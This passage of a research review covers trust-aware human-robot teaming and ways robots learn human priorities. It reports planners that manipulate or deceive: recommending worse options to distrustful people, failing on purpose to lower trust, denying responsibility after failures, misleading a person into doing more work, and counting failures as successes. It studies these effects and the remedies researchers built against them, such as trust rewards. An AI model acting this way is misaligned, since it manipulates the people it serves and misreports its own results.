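| Adaptive learner | Learned from the person | Learned from the person | Learned from the person |

A non-learner can record its own failures as successes. Suppose its health weight is 0.5, the penalties for injury and delay are equal, and it sends a person with a health weight of 0.8 into an occupied site unprotected. By the robot's weights, the injury and the delay are equally bad, and a tie counts as a success. Its estimate of trust therefore goes up while the person's trust goes down. The robot refits its trust model to the ratings that participants give after each site, but if it records no failures, no parameter setting can make the predicted trust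 fall.

Bhat and colleagues expected the non-adaptive learner's advice to differ somewhat from the non-learner's, even though both pursue the same goals, because the non-adaptive learner has a better estimate of how the person will react. A calculation with the simulation's numbers shows how the difference can arise. If the robot's weight is 0.5, the person's weight is 0.8, their trust is 0.60 and the threat level is 0.9, then going in unprotected is better by 0.5 points by the robot's weights. Recommending it would change what the person does about 60% of the time, for an expected gain of 0.3 points. But the person would probably meet a gunman and blame the advice, and their expected trust would fall to 0.51, compared with 0.62 if the robot recommended protection.

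The extra trust helps this robot at sites with a reading of 0.1, where the person, deciding alone, sends for needless protection 23% of the time. Each of those delays loses 4.5 points by the robot's weights. About four such sites would make up for the 0.3 points it gave up, even if the robot discounts the future by 10% per site. A non-adaptive learner that plans far enough ahead would therefore recommend protection here, against its own weights, to have more influence later.

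### Profiting from distrust

That robot gains by keeping the person's trust, but in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang found that a planner can also gain by destroying it. They simulated an earlier, 15-site version of the search task, in which the robot advises the person whether to put on heavy protective gear. The person and the robot had the same reward function, so a conflict of values could not explain the result.

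This happened because the robot assumed that people who distrust it do the opposite of what it says (the reverse-psychology model), rather than decide for themselves (the disuse model). At a single site, let the better option be the one with the higher expected reward, and let $p$ be the probability that the person would choose it on their own. The probability that they take it is as follows.

| | Robot recommends the better option | Robot recommends the worse option | Difference |
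|---|---|---|---|
| Disuse | $t + (1-t)p$ | $(1-t)p$ | $t$ |
| Reverse psychology | $t$ | $1-t$ | $2t-1$ |

Under the disuse model, a person who doesn't comply decides alone, so recommending the better option never makes them less likely to choose it. Under the reverse-psychology model, they do the opposite of what the robot recommends, so when trust is below 0.5, recommending the better option makes them less likely to choose it and the robot earns more by recommending the worse one. For a person with a health weight of 0.8 and trust of 0.3, at a threat level of 0.7, the expected reward under the reverse-psychology model is −4.5 for recommending the better option and −3.1 for recommending the worse one. Under the disuse model, the expected rewards are −2.1 and −3.1.

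In the simulations, the robot's best recommendation switched to the opposite action when trust crossed 0.5. Very low trust was about as useful to the planner as very high trust, because a person who reliably does the opposite is as easy to influence as one who reliably complies. Each piece of bad advice also lowered trust further, making the person more likely to do the opposite of the next recommendation. Even at neutral trust, the planner tended to lower it, because failures changed trust twice as much as successes and so made the person's behaviour predictable sooner.

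This strategy helps the team only if people behave this way. The results below are averaged over 10,000 runs of missions that began with trust at 0.33 and a robot with accurate scans. Scores closer to zero are better. The last two columns show results with an added reward for gaining trust.

| Robot assumes | Person's actual behaviour | Score, task reward only | Final trust | Score with trust reward | Final trust |
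|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse psychology | Reverse psychology | −768 | 0.22 | −833 | 0.35 |
| Reverse psychology | Disuse | −809 | 0.22 | −763 | 0.35 |
| Disuse | Disuse | −711 | 0.48 | −713 | 0.48 |
| Disuse | Reverse psychology | −878 | 0.48 | −877 | 0.48 |

The manipulative robot scored 110 points better than a robot that assumed disuse when people did the opposite of what they were told, but 98 points worse when people decided for themselves. It left trust at 0.22 in both cases, and Guo, Shi and Yang warn that such a robot may eventually have no users. Their evidence that reverse psychology happens comes from research on people dealing with other people, so a designer would take a considerable risk by building it into a robot.

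### Paying the robot to earn trust

The trust reward in the last two columns was their remedy. The robot's reward at site $k$ becomes

$$R_t(k) = R_m(k) + \lambda(k)\,\mathbb{1}(A_k)$$

where $R_m$ is the task reward and $\mathbb{1}(A_k)$ is 1 if the advice at that site earns trust and 0 otherwise. The bonus $\lambda(k)$ shrinks from about 30 points at the first site to almost nothing at the fifteenth. For comparison, wearing the gear at an empty site, or going without it at an occupied one, cost the team between 44 and 49 points. An early bonus of that size is enough to make the robot give sound advice at most trust levels, and once it has built up trust, sound advice also pays in task reward. At the last site the bonus is negligible, and the robot went back to giving distrustful people bad advice.

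When trust started low, the remedy lowered the robot's score by 65 points with people who really did the opposite, but it recovered 46 of the 98 points that the robot lost by wrongly expecting people to do the opposite. When trust started at 0.67, the remedy lowered the score by almost nothing. Bhat and colleagues included a similar bonus, which also shrank over the mission, in their 2022 experiment.

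Choosing the size of the bonus by hand gives no guarantee about how much performance the team will lose. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, derived a bonus with a known limit. They assign each level of trust a score $\Phi$, called a potential, and pay the robot $\gamma\Phi(\text{next}) - \Phi(\text{current})$ at each site. Over a mission of $N$ sites, with the usual discounting, the intermediate terms cancel:

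$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \gamma^{\,n-1}\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{n+1}) - \Phi(s_n)\right] = \gamma^{N}\Phi(s_{N+1}) - \Phi(s_1)$$

Here $s_n$ is the state of trust before site $n$. The starting state is fixed, so the robot can increase its total bonus only by ending the mission with a higher potential. If the designer chooses $\Phi$ so that its possible final values differ by at most $\gamma^{-N}\varepsilon$, the robot will never give up more than $\varepsilon$ points of expected task reward for a larger bonus.

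They tried this on a simulated first site with a threat level of only 0.06, where the sound advice is to go without the gear. With $\varepsilon$ at zero, the robot's advice flipped at a trust of 0.5, as before. With $\varepsilon$ at 30, the robot also gave sound advice to people with somewhat less trust, and at 300 it did so at most levels of trust. The designer still has to decide how much performance to give up.

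### Does the disuse model solve the problem?

Another approach is to change the assumption about people. Bhat and colleagues (2023) claim that switching to the disuse model "gets rid of this trust manipulation issue" as long as the person's and the robot's values are aligned, so the robot needs no bonus for gaining trust.

The claim is correct for a single site, since recommending the better option always helps under the disuse model. The 2021 simulations also support it for longer missions. The robot that assumed disuse did not manipulate people, and adding the trust reward barely changed its score.

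Over several sites, however, the claim is not strictly true, because the robot plans on expected rewards while people judge advice by outcomes. Consider a robot and a person who both have a health weight of 0.8, at a site with a threat level of 0.26. Using protection has a slightly higher expected reward, −2.00 against −2.08. But the site will probably be empty, so advice to wait for the armoured robot will look wrong about three times out of four. If trust is 0.60 and the gains are 1 and 2 as before, advice to wait leaves an expected trust of 0.54, and advice to go in unprotected leaves 0.60. Recommending the worse option lowers the team's expected reward by less than 0.05 points now, and the extra trust could make up for that over a handful of later sites. A robot that plans ahead would therefore sometimes recommend the option that is likely to look right instead of the one that is best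 for the person.

This distortion is small and occurs only near the person's threshold, where the choice hardly matters. It is also much milder than the behaviour in the 2021 simulations, because the robot is trying to keep trust rather than lose it. Still, a planner that gives sound advice may not keep people's trust. In their 2024 simulations, Bhat and colleagues found low trust even in a perfectly aligned pair when both members were extremely cautious, because the advice so often looked needlessly careful.

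The result for disuse in the 2021 simulations depended on the robot treating its own scan as accurate. When Guo, Shi and Yang had the planner treat the person's earlier intelligence report as accurate instead, low trust became more valuable than high trust, because the planner then predicted better outcomes for people who ignored the robot.

The claim doesn't apply when values differ, and *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) gives an example. A person and a robot set a table together over two rounds. Both want plates on the table, and each would rather have the other carry them. The robot knows both objectives, but the person has to infer the robot's from its actions. If the person knew how little effort carrying takes the robot, the robot's best plan would be to bring two plates in each round. If the person instead assumes that the robot's actions aren't meant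 to influence them, the robot does better by bringing one plate and stopping. The person concludes that carrying is hard for the robot and fetches two plates. The table ends up with three plates instead of four, the robot's score rises from 2.4 to 2.8, and the person's falls from 4 to 2.

That robot misled the person because doing so was the best plan given its objective and its model of them, although nobody had programmed it to mislead. Losey and Sadigh see a legitimate use for this in assistive robots, whose users may come to rely on them too much. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) builds a similar trade-off into a controller for negotiating with people in traffic. Its planner penalises the robot for seeming easy to exploit and for behaving too erratically for people to trust.

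This also applies to an adaptive learner at the start of a mission. If it starts from a uniform prior, it is misaligned with a cautious person, and the condition in the 2023 claim holds only after it has learned that person's reward weight.

### When more trust makes the team worse

All the trust rewards above treat higher trust as good for the team. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) found that whether higher trust helps depends on what the robot can do. In the study's task, a robot arm clears three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Before each move, the person can let the robot continue or step in and pick up the object themselves. The team earns most if the robot moves the glass successfully, and loses most if the robot breaks it. The robot treats trust as hidden, since it has no slider to read,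 and estimates it from how its own attempts have gone and whether the person steps in.

Planning around trust helped when the robot never failed. The robot that did this moved the bottles first, where people had little reason to step in, and left the glass until people had seen the robot succeed. A robot that ignored trust moved the glass first. With the trust-planning robot, participants stepped in to save the glass 31% less often in an online experiment with 201 people and 71% less often in a laboratory experiment with 20. The team's score was significantly higher in both. Average trust did not differ significantly between the two robots, so the benefit seems to have come from attempting the risky object later rather than from higher overall trust.

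Chen and colleagues then gave the robot a 90% chance of breaking the glass and allowed it to fail on purpose. The team did best if the person took the glass, but someone who trusted the robot wouldn't. The best plan was for the robot to reach for the can first, as a test. If the person let it carry on, the robot inferred that trust was too high and deliberately failed with the bottles, so that the person would step in before it reached the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this plan averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a plan that maximised trust.

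They tested the careful ordering of objects with people, but the deliberate failures only in simulation. The simulation used a model of behaviour fitted to data from 222 online participants. Including trust in that model added parameters but improved its fit only slightly (a log-likelihood of −153.4, against −156.4 without it). The result shows that maximising trust can be the wrong goal, but it is weak evidence that real people would respond to staged failures as the plan requires.

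Maximising trust could also reward dishonesty. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) examined what a robot can say after a failed delivery of medicine: a short or long explanation, an apology with a promise, or a denial of responsibility. It reports that denial was the most effective at keeping trust high, with a probability of 0.88 that a trusting person stayed trusting. A planner that used this model with trust as its only goal would deny responsibility for its failures.

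A robot can also plan around the beliefs behind a person's trust. In *Getting to Know One Another* (2020), the planner helped the person and the robot form more accurate beliefs about each other's intentions and capabilities. Over repeated interactions, this improved both the team's performance and the person's trust.

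## How else can people show a robot what they want during a task?

In the search task, participants reveal their priorities only by following or rejecting advice. Each choice has two options and depends on trust as well as priorities. Researchers working with other robots have let people push the robot's arm, choose between recorded motions, vote on plans or press a thumbs-up button. Some of these signals carry much more information than a rejected recommendation, but they can take more of the person's time and attention.

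### Pushing the arm

A person beside a robot arm can correct it by pushing it. Ordinary control software yields to the push and then returns the arm to its planned path, so the person may have to push again. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) instead treated the push as evidence that the robot's reward weights were wrong.

Their robot scores a motion on several features, such as how upright it keeps a cup and how close the cup stays to the table. Each feature has a reward weight, and the robot plans the motion with the highest weighted total. When someone pushes the arm, the robot bends its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push, keeping the start and end points fixed, and takes the result as the motion the person wanted. It then compares the two motions and updates its weights:

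$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,[\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)]$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the robot's current list of weights, $\Phi(\xi_r)$ and $\Phi(\xi_h)$ are the feature scores of the planned and corrected motions, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The update raises the weights of features that score higher on the corrected motion than on the planned one and lowers the weights of those that score lower. The robot immediately replans and carries out the rest of the task with the new weights.

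Suppose the planned motion scores 0.2 for closeness to the table and 0.9 for uprightness. The person presses the arm down, but the push also tilts the cup a little, so the corrected motion scores 0.6 for closeness and 0.8 for uprightness. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the weight on closeness rises by 0.2, as the person intended, but the weight on uprightness also falls by 0.05. The person may need to push again to undo this unintended change.

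The rule comes from the same kind of softmax model that Bhat and colleagues use. Losey and colleagues assume that a person is more likely to make a correction the more it improves the motion according to that person's weights, and less likely the further it departs from the plan, because pushing takes effort. The robot keeps only its best estimate of the weights so that it can respond while the person is still pushing. Unlike the robot in the search task, it therefore doesn't track its uncertainty.

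If nobody pushes the robot, the two motions are identical, so their difference is zero and the weights do not change. A person who lets a bad motion pass out of trust or politeness therefore does not mislead this robot, although they would mislead the one in the search task. The robot also gets no confirmation of its weights when the person is satisfied with its motion.

Ten people tried the method with an arm that carried a cup. In three tasks, the arm began with the wrong weights and tilted the cup, lifted it too high or passed it over a laptop. Each person also worked with an arm that gave way to pushes but learned nothing from them. With the learning arm, people pushed with less force and for less time, and the motion came closer to the desired one. On a seven-point scale, their average rating of how well the robot understood them was 5.1 for the learning arm and 1.7 for the other, and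 their rating of how little effort it required was 5.1 compared with 1.25. They did not find the learning arm significantly more predictable. One participant said that after a hard push "it would seem to fall into another mode".

Losey and colleagues chose the desired motions and demonstrated them beforehand. The experiment therefore shows that people can push the robot to convey priorities they were given, but it does not test whether the robot can learn priorities that only the person knows.

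A second study with 12 people looked at accidental changes like the tilted cup. After a push, one version of the robot updated every weight, and the other updated only the weight of the feature that had changed most. Updating one weight at a time gave a more accurate final result when two weights were wrong at the start. When only one was wrong, it protected the correct weight but fixed the wrong one less accurately. With the one-at-a-time version, people made fewer corrections that moved the weights in the wrong direction and felt less need to undo things, but they did not use significantly less time or force.

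### The moment people step in

These updates use how a person changes a motion but not when. Someone who watches the arm for five seconds before grabbing it has tolerated its motion until then. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) also used that timing. It drew on 876 corrections that 120 people made while supervising an arm that picked up and placed objects.

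The method turns each correction into many small comparisons. It treats each moment of the corrected motion as better than the matching moment of the motion it replaced. It also assumes that things were getting steadily worse before the person stepped in, so each of those earlier moments counts as better than the one after it. A learning algorithm then fits a function that gives the better moment in each pair a higher value.

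Comparisons from after the intervention were particularly good for working out the goal of the task. Those from before it were better for predicting when the person would step in, with an average error of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.18. Wang also tried assuming that the motion first improved and then deteriorated, but the simpler assumption of steady decline worked better. A model that combined both sets of comparisons did about as well on each test as the better set alone, and it worked for people whose corrections were not in the training data.

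The goal in this experiment, though, was a position in the workspace, whereas a reward weight describes a trade-off between goals. Wang also did not use the learned values to control a robot. Timing clearly carries information about what people find acceptable, but nobody has yet shown that this method reduces how many corrections people need to make.

### Choosing between two behaviours

People can also judge motions without producing any. They watch two recordings and pick the one they prefer. The usual model for such choices, the Bradley-Terry model, gives the probability that a person prefers behaviour $A$ to behaviour $B$ as

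$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the total rewards of the two behaviours by the person's own reward function. This is the softmax from the search task, with two options and a rationality coefficient of 1. If the reward is a weighted sum of features and the person picks $A$, a learner that makes this choice more probable changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(1-P)\,[\Phi(A)-\Phi(B)]$$

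with $P$ as the probability that it had given to that choice. The bracket is the same feature difference as in a physical correction. The factor in front makes the step large when the choice is surprising and close to zero when the learner already expected it.

Comparisons can separate people whose choices during a task look alike. In the search task, people with health weights of 0.6 and 0.8 prefer the same options at the drone's usual readings. Suppose both compare two finished missions. In one, the soldier waited three times for the armoured robot and was unhurt. In the other, the soldier waited once and suffered one injury. With penalties of 10 for each wait and each injury, the probability of picking the injury-free mission is 0.12 for the person with the 0.6 weight and 0.98 for the person with the 0.8 weight. Their answers don't depend on how dangerous they think a site is, because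 the outcomes are already known, or on trust, because no robot has recommended either mission.

A person may prefer one route because it is shorter, smoother or further from an obstacle, and a single choice does not show which reason applied. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore asked people to tick their reasons as well. They collected 350 comparisons of a simulated vehicle driving off-road to a goal, with tags such as "safe clearance" and "smoothness". They then trained one neural network to predict both the preferred route and the tags. The tags affect the reward only indirectly, by influencing the internal features from which the network calculates it.

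The researchers then froze the network and trained the vehicle on the ordinary task reward plus 0.1 or 0.2 times the learned human reward. They also tested penalizing learned rewards that were very large or changed sharply from moment to moment, a correction that needs no human input. Three judges picked the better of two routes without knowing which vehicle had taken each one.

| Reward learned from | Reached the goal, human reward × 0.1 | Judges' preference, × 0.1 | Reached the goal, × 0.2 | Judges' preference, × 0.2 |
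|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7% | 33.1% | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reason tags | 73.3% | 65.4% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Choices and penalty | 75.0% | 68.3% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Choices, tags and penalty | 78.3% | 67.2% | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Reason tags clearly improved on choices alone, but the penalty helped at least as much. Once the penalty was in place, the judges noticed little further improvement from the tags. These results, from only three judges and one simulated task, give a designer little reason to ask people for the extra work of adding tags.

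### Voting on the plans of robots that explain themselves

In Yuan and colleagues' Scout Exploration Game, a human commander judges the plans of three scouts during the task. The map is a 20-by-20 grid of tiles, and the commander sees only what the scouts have uncovered. Each round, every scout proposes one plan. If the commander rejects it, the scout makes a new plan with updated weights and carries it out without asking again. A game took about 18 rounds of feedback.

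The scouts start by giving each of the four goals a weight of 25%. For each proposal, they calculate the probability $p$ that the commander would accept it if their current weights were right. They then shift the weights in proportion to

$$(m-p)\,[f(\text{with the route})-f(\text{without it})]$$

where $m$ is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, and $f$ measures how far the team's plans advance each goal. This is again a feature difference multiplied by surprise. A further step assumes that the commander is trying to teach. The scouts consider the eight possible combinations of votes on three proposals, and give extra credit to weights for which the commander's actual votes were the most helpful reply.

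The scouts always propose the plan that is best by their current weights. They would often learn most by asking about a plan they were unsure of, but Yuan and colleagues decided against this because odd proposals could make the scouts look unreliable. Proposing their current best plan also gives the commander a chance to see what the weights are.

A third of the 135 participants saw only the proposals. Another third also saw one sentence on each proposal's main benefit, for example that the route was among the top 1% for saving time. The rest saw a fuller explanation that included the drawbacks and how the scouts' weights had changed. The researchers measured how well the scouts' ranking of the four goals matched the assigned one, using a rank correlation that is 1 for the same order and about 0 for unrelated orders. The correlation reached about 0.2 without explanations, 0.4 with brief ones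 and 0.5 with full ones. Ignoring ties, that means about 3.6, 4.2 and 4.5 of the six pairs of goals were in the right order.

The difference appeared within the first quarter of the game. The scouts learned in the same way in every group, so it must have arisen because people who knew why a scout proposed a route gave more useful feedback when they voted. The advantage of full over brief explanations was not significant. Yuan and colleagues also excluded 13 of 148 participants from these figures as outliers, so the scouts may have learned less reliably than the averages suggest.

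### Teaching on purpose

The Michigan robot assumes that a person makes each choice to get the best result at that site. But a person who knows that a robot is learning from them may have a reason to choose differently. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a two-player game in which both players receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The person therefore gains from teaching and the robot gains from learning, even though the reward function doesn't directly reward either.

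"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" distinguishes between serving a person's reward and adopting it as the robot's own. A robot that learns that someone wants coffee should bring them coffee, not want coffee for itself. In the paper's game, the robot's goal is always to serve the person, and it learns only how to do so. The distinction makes no practical difference in the search task, because an adaptive learner that adopts a health weight of 0.8 applies it to the soldier's health and the team's time.

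In one example, a person values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1-\theta$, and the robot knows only that $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1. The person goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 of one item or 50 of each. If $\theta$ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to the person and one of each is worth 1.00, so someone who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would conclude that they preferred staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, their own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

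The person should therefore make one of each whenever $1+50$ is more than both $92\theta$ and $92(1-\theta)$, which holds when $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. Someone acting alone would do so only at exactly 0.5. This example proves that the best demonstration for a learner can differ from the best way to do the task. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated demonstrations on a grid with 500 random reward functions. A demonstrator who went straight to the most valuable spot taught the robot little about the rest of the map. One who visited several valuable areas gave up some reward, but the robot performed much better afterwards.

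Deliberate teaching can mislead a robot that treats every choice as the person's true preference. Suppose a person in the search task has a health weight of 0.8 and wants to emphasize safety. At a site with a threat level of only 0.1, they reject the advice to go in unprotected, even though it matches their actual weight. If the robot had considered weights of 0.8 and 0.95 equally likely, it would now give 0.95 a probability of 0.73. A robot that allowed for exaggeration would change its estimate less.

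But to expect exaggeration, the robot has to model a person who is modelling the robot, and so on. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that stopping this recursion early still gives an exact solution for a class of problems in which a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. The search task is harder because one choice between two options cannot determine a weight that may lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

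A teacher also has to know what the learner has understood so far. Earlier methods assumed that the person could see the robot's belief. In *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, AAAI 2026), a simulated person instead estimates that belief by keeping 100 guesses about it. After each robot action, the person gives more weight to the guesses under which that action was likely and less to the others. The person then chooses an action, taking into account how it will change the robot's belief.

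Li and colleagues tested the method in two small simulated worlds. In one, a person and a robot pick ingredients for a dish that only the person knows, and in the other they collect rewards on a grid. The robot identified the person's preferences better than three existing methods did. The result depended on how reliably the simulated person chose good actions. With a rationality coefficient of 0.5, the two never came to agree on what the robot believed. With a coefficient of 1 they took about 260 steps, and with 10 they took about 80. (A search mission has 40 sites.)

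Agreement about the robot's belief did not guarantee that the belief was right. The most rational simulated people reached the closest agreement, but the robot learned their preferences less well than those of simulated people with a rationality coefficient of 5. Li and colleagues think the most rational people took fewer actions that were useful for teaching.

The simulations show that the method can work if people track a robot's belief in this way and choose by the formula that the robot assumes, but not that people do either. The comparison also favours the new method, because the simulated person's behaviour changed with the algorithm. With methods that had no joint value function for the pair, the simulated person ignored the robot's actions when choosing, so some of the improvement may come from the simulated person teaching better.

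### Showing people what the robot has learned

Yuan and colleagues tested this with real people by asking commanders, every two rounds, to set four sliders to the weights they thought the scouts were using. People who saw only the proposals were no more accurate at the end of the game than at the beginning. Those who also saw explanations improved, and those who saw full explanations were the most accurate. In that game, watching the robots was not enough for people to work out what the robots had learned, although the simulated person in the AAAI method works it out that way.

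People given full explanations understood the scouts' weights more accurately than people given brief ones, but the scouts learned about equally well from both groups, with no significant difference. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people may have had no attention left for the extra detail. With eight combinations of votes to choose from, a rough idea of the weights may also have been enough to find the best one.

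MIT CSAIL's *Thesis Defense*, the abstract of a doctoral thesis on "transparent value alignment", argues that direct feedback about what a robot has inferred can help people teach it more efficiently. In the search task, this feedback could simply be a display of the robot's current estimate of the health weight. A participant who saw 0.5 and cared more about health than that would know that a rejection was worthwhile.

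### Learning during the task or between sessions

Only some of these designs let a person see the effect of their feedback before the task is over.

| What the person does | When the robot's reward changes | What it takes from the person |
|---|---|---|
| Follows or rejects advice in the search task | After every site | Nothing beyond the decision itself |
| Pushes the arm (Losey and colleagues) | During the motion | Physical effort, though less than with an arm that does not learn |
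| Steps in at a certain moment (Wang) | Offline, from stored corrections | Constant supervision |
| Compares recordings and gives reasons (Nayak and colleagues) | Between sessions, then fixed | 350 comparisons with tags |
| Votes on three plans (Yuan and colleagues) | After every round | About 18 rounds of votes |
| Gives a teaching demonstration (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) | In a learning phase before the robot acts alone | Some reward given up during the demonstration |
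| Teaches while tracking the robot's belief (Li and colleagues) | After every step, in simulation | An estimate of what the robot believes |

The timing depends mostly on what the robot has to compute. After a push or a vote, the robot adjusts a few weights with a simple formula. A neural network that predicts preferences needs hundreds of examples, and the robot must then practise with the new reward before its behaviour improves. The network that Nayak and colleagues trained could not respond to someone who changed their mind halfway through a drive.

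A robot could use both kinds of learning. Before a mission, a person could compare a few finished missions on a screen, which would give the robot a prior based on that person's answers instead of other people's data. The person's choices during the mission could then correct that prior. The comparisons would take a few minutes, but people might judge a finished mission differently from one they are in the middle of.

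### Who should start the feedback?

When people give feedback as a separate activity alongside their work, they can offer it when they like or the robot can ask for it. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) compared the two at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a robot on a reward learned from people's judgments. The paper reviews earlier work and then reports an experiment in virtual reality.

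A review of 20 studies found that people gave robots several kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations, and that no single method dominated. The review searched one database for papers from 2020 to 2025, screened 199 records, and kept studies in which real people gave feedback to a robot and researchers measured the effects on both the people and the robot. Many of the robots trained in simulation before working with people, because human feedback alone was not enough to teach them the task. Half of the studies were pilots with fewer than 25 participants.

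Five of the 20 studies measured satisfaction and five measured mental workload. Only one measured trust, and only one measured how safe people felt. This is a striking gap for robots that work beside people, but it applies only to these 20 studies, which do not include the experiment by Yuan and colleagues or any by the Michigan group, all of which measured trust. Coroiu and colleagues acknowledge that their search may have missed relevant work that uses other terms.

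In the experiment, participants wore a headset and stood at a workstation in a virtual factory, sorting the contents of crates by colour. A humanoid robot brought the crates and carried the sorted ones to a conveyor belt, crossing the paths of two other robots on the way. It stopped whenever it came within a metre of anyone, so it never collided with them. Participants also answered the question "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

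For 21 people, the question appeared after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor. The other 23 could open it whenever they wanted by pressing a button on the controller. Each session lasted up to 15 minutes, and afterwards everyone filled in questionnaires about how safe and in control they had felt and how demanding the work had been.

People who could answer only when asked did so 9.2 times on average, compared with 5.2 times for those who chose when to answer. The extra answers did not noticeably raise their workload, and they spent about as long on each one. But their answers were less informative. They gave a thumbs-up 93% of the time, compared with 78% in the other group, and their answers had almost no relation to how safe they later said they had felt. Each additional unit on the normalised safety scale multiplied the odds of a thumbs-up by about 1.07 in this group, compared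 with about 2.9 among people who chose when to answer.

The difference between these two relationships was credibly above zero (1.0 in the statistical model's units, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 1.9). But the lower end is close to zero, and the model treats each person's answers as independent of one another, which tends to make such intervals too narrow. Coroiu and colleagues also suggest that volunteered feedback was more sensitive to physical danger, but their estimates do not support this. The difference in sensitivity could be zero, and its sign implies that a close approach by the robot made a thumbs-up slightly less likely only in the prompted group.

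The prompts may have worked poorly because of their timing and wording, which a better design could fix. They appeared just after the robot finished a job, when people may have been inclined to approve. The wording may also have encouraged people to say yes, because a robot that always stops in time has in a sense kept a sufficient distance. Asking at random moments whether the robot had come uncomfortably close might have produced better answers.

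Four more people completed the session without giving any feedback, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. A robot that relies on volunteered feedback would learn nothing from people like these. The experiment also did not test what matters most for alignment, which is whether training on the scarcer but more informative feedback would produce a better robot. The robot followed the same navigation rules throughout, and Coroiu and colleagues report no training on the answers. They also did not measure trust.

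A robot could also estimate its own uncertainty and ask for help when that uncertainty is high. Zhao (2026) proposes this in *Integrating Learning and Collaboration for Human-Robot Alignment*, arguing that current methods expect people to supervise constantly and to know exactly where the robot is going wrong. But Zhao found that a robot's uncertainty only partly matches people's sense of when they need to intervene, so the robot will sometimes interrupt a person who sees nothing wrong and sometimes carry on when that person would have stopped it.

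## When does a mismatch in values cost trust in simulation?

Learning a person's priorities takes effort from that person, which is worthwhile only if a mismatch does harm. Bhat and colleagues tested for this harm in the simulation study that opens their 2024 chapter. They paired simulated people with robots that made recommendations, varied the weight each gave to health, and recorded the person's trust in the robot at the end of the mission.

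The researchers gave each simulated person a set of parameters for the Beta trust model, which they had fitted to participants in their 2022 experiment. The robot didn't know these parameters and had to estimate them from the person's trust ratings. The person chose actions according to the disuse model and used their own weights to judge each recommendation by its outcome.

Every site in a town had the same chance of having a gunman, 0.3 in the low-risk missions and 0.7 in the high-risk ones. The drone's readings again clustered near 0.1 and 0.9, and the penalty was 10 for an injury and 10 for a delay.

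### Four regions of trust

Bhat and colleagues plotted final trust against the person's and the robot's health weights and found four regions. Trust was high when both weights favoured health or both favoured time, but it could fall very low when a cautious person had a risk-taking robot, or the reverse. The contrast was much sharper at a threat level of 0.7 than at 0.3. In further runs with fixed weights and varying threat levels, roughly matched pairs built up trust, while mismatched pairs kept it in safe towns and lost it in dangerous ones.

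A simplified calculation shows where this pattern comes from. Suppose the drone always reads 0.1 at an empty site and 0.9 at an occupied one, and the robot considers only the immediate reward. Trust starts at 0.60 (6 good experiences and 4 bad), with gains of 1 for a success and 2 for a failure, as in the earlier examples. The trust model gives these values after 40 sites.

| Person's health weight | Robot's health weight | Where the advice fails | Final trust, threat level 0.3 | Final trust, threat level 0.7 |
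|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | Nowhere | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | Nowhere | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | Occupied sites | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | Occupied sites | 0.55 | 0.23 |

In both mismatched pairs, the robot and the person prefer not to wait for the armoured robot when a site is empty. They disagree only when a gunman is inside, so the advice fails exactly as often as a gunman is present. This holds even for the cautious robot with the impatient person, because with an accurate drone the cautious robot rarely recommends protection in a safe town.

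Whether the two weights are on the same side of 0.5 matters more than how far apart they are. If a person's weight is 0.1 and the robot's is 0.45, they differ by 0.35, but the person never wants protection and the robot never recommends it. If the person's weight is 0.45 and the robot's is 0.55, they differ by 0.1, but at a reading of 0.9 the robot recommends protection, which causes a delay that this person thinks is worse than an injury.

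Bhat and colleagues conclude that "value alignment is only necessary for trust when the risks are high". In their simulation, high risk means that gunmen are common, and they did not vary how badly a gunman hurts the soldier. The trust model also records only whether the advice succeeded or failed, so advice that loses a fraction of a point lowers trust as much as advice that gets the soldier killed. The simulation is therefore not evidence that misaligned values are harmless when accidents are rare but catastrophic.

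### Adapting compared with a fixed weight of 0.5

Bhat and colleagues then compared an adaptive robot, which started from a uniform prior, with a robot whose health weight stayed at 0.5, the mean of that prior. People with health weights below 0.5 ended with about equally high trust in both robots. People with weights above 0.5 lost trust in the fixed robot, especially in dangerous towns, but not in the adaptive one.

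The threshold for protection, $1/(1+d)$, explains the split, because a robot with its weight fixed at 0.5 never recommends protection. That suits anyone with a lower weight, and the robot would give them the same advice if it learned their exact weight. A person with a weight of 0.7 wants protection at any reading above 0.43, so the fixed robot gives them the wrong advice at every occupied site.

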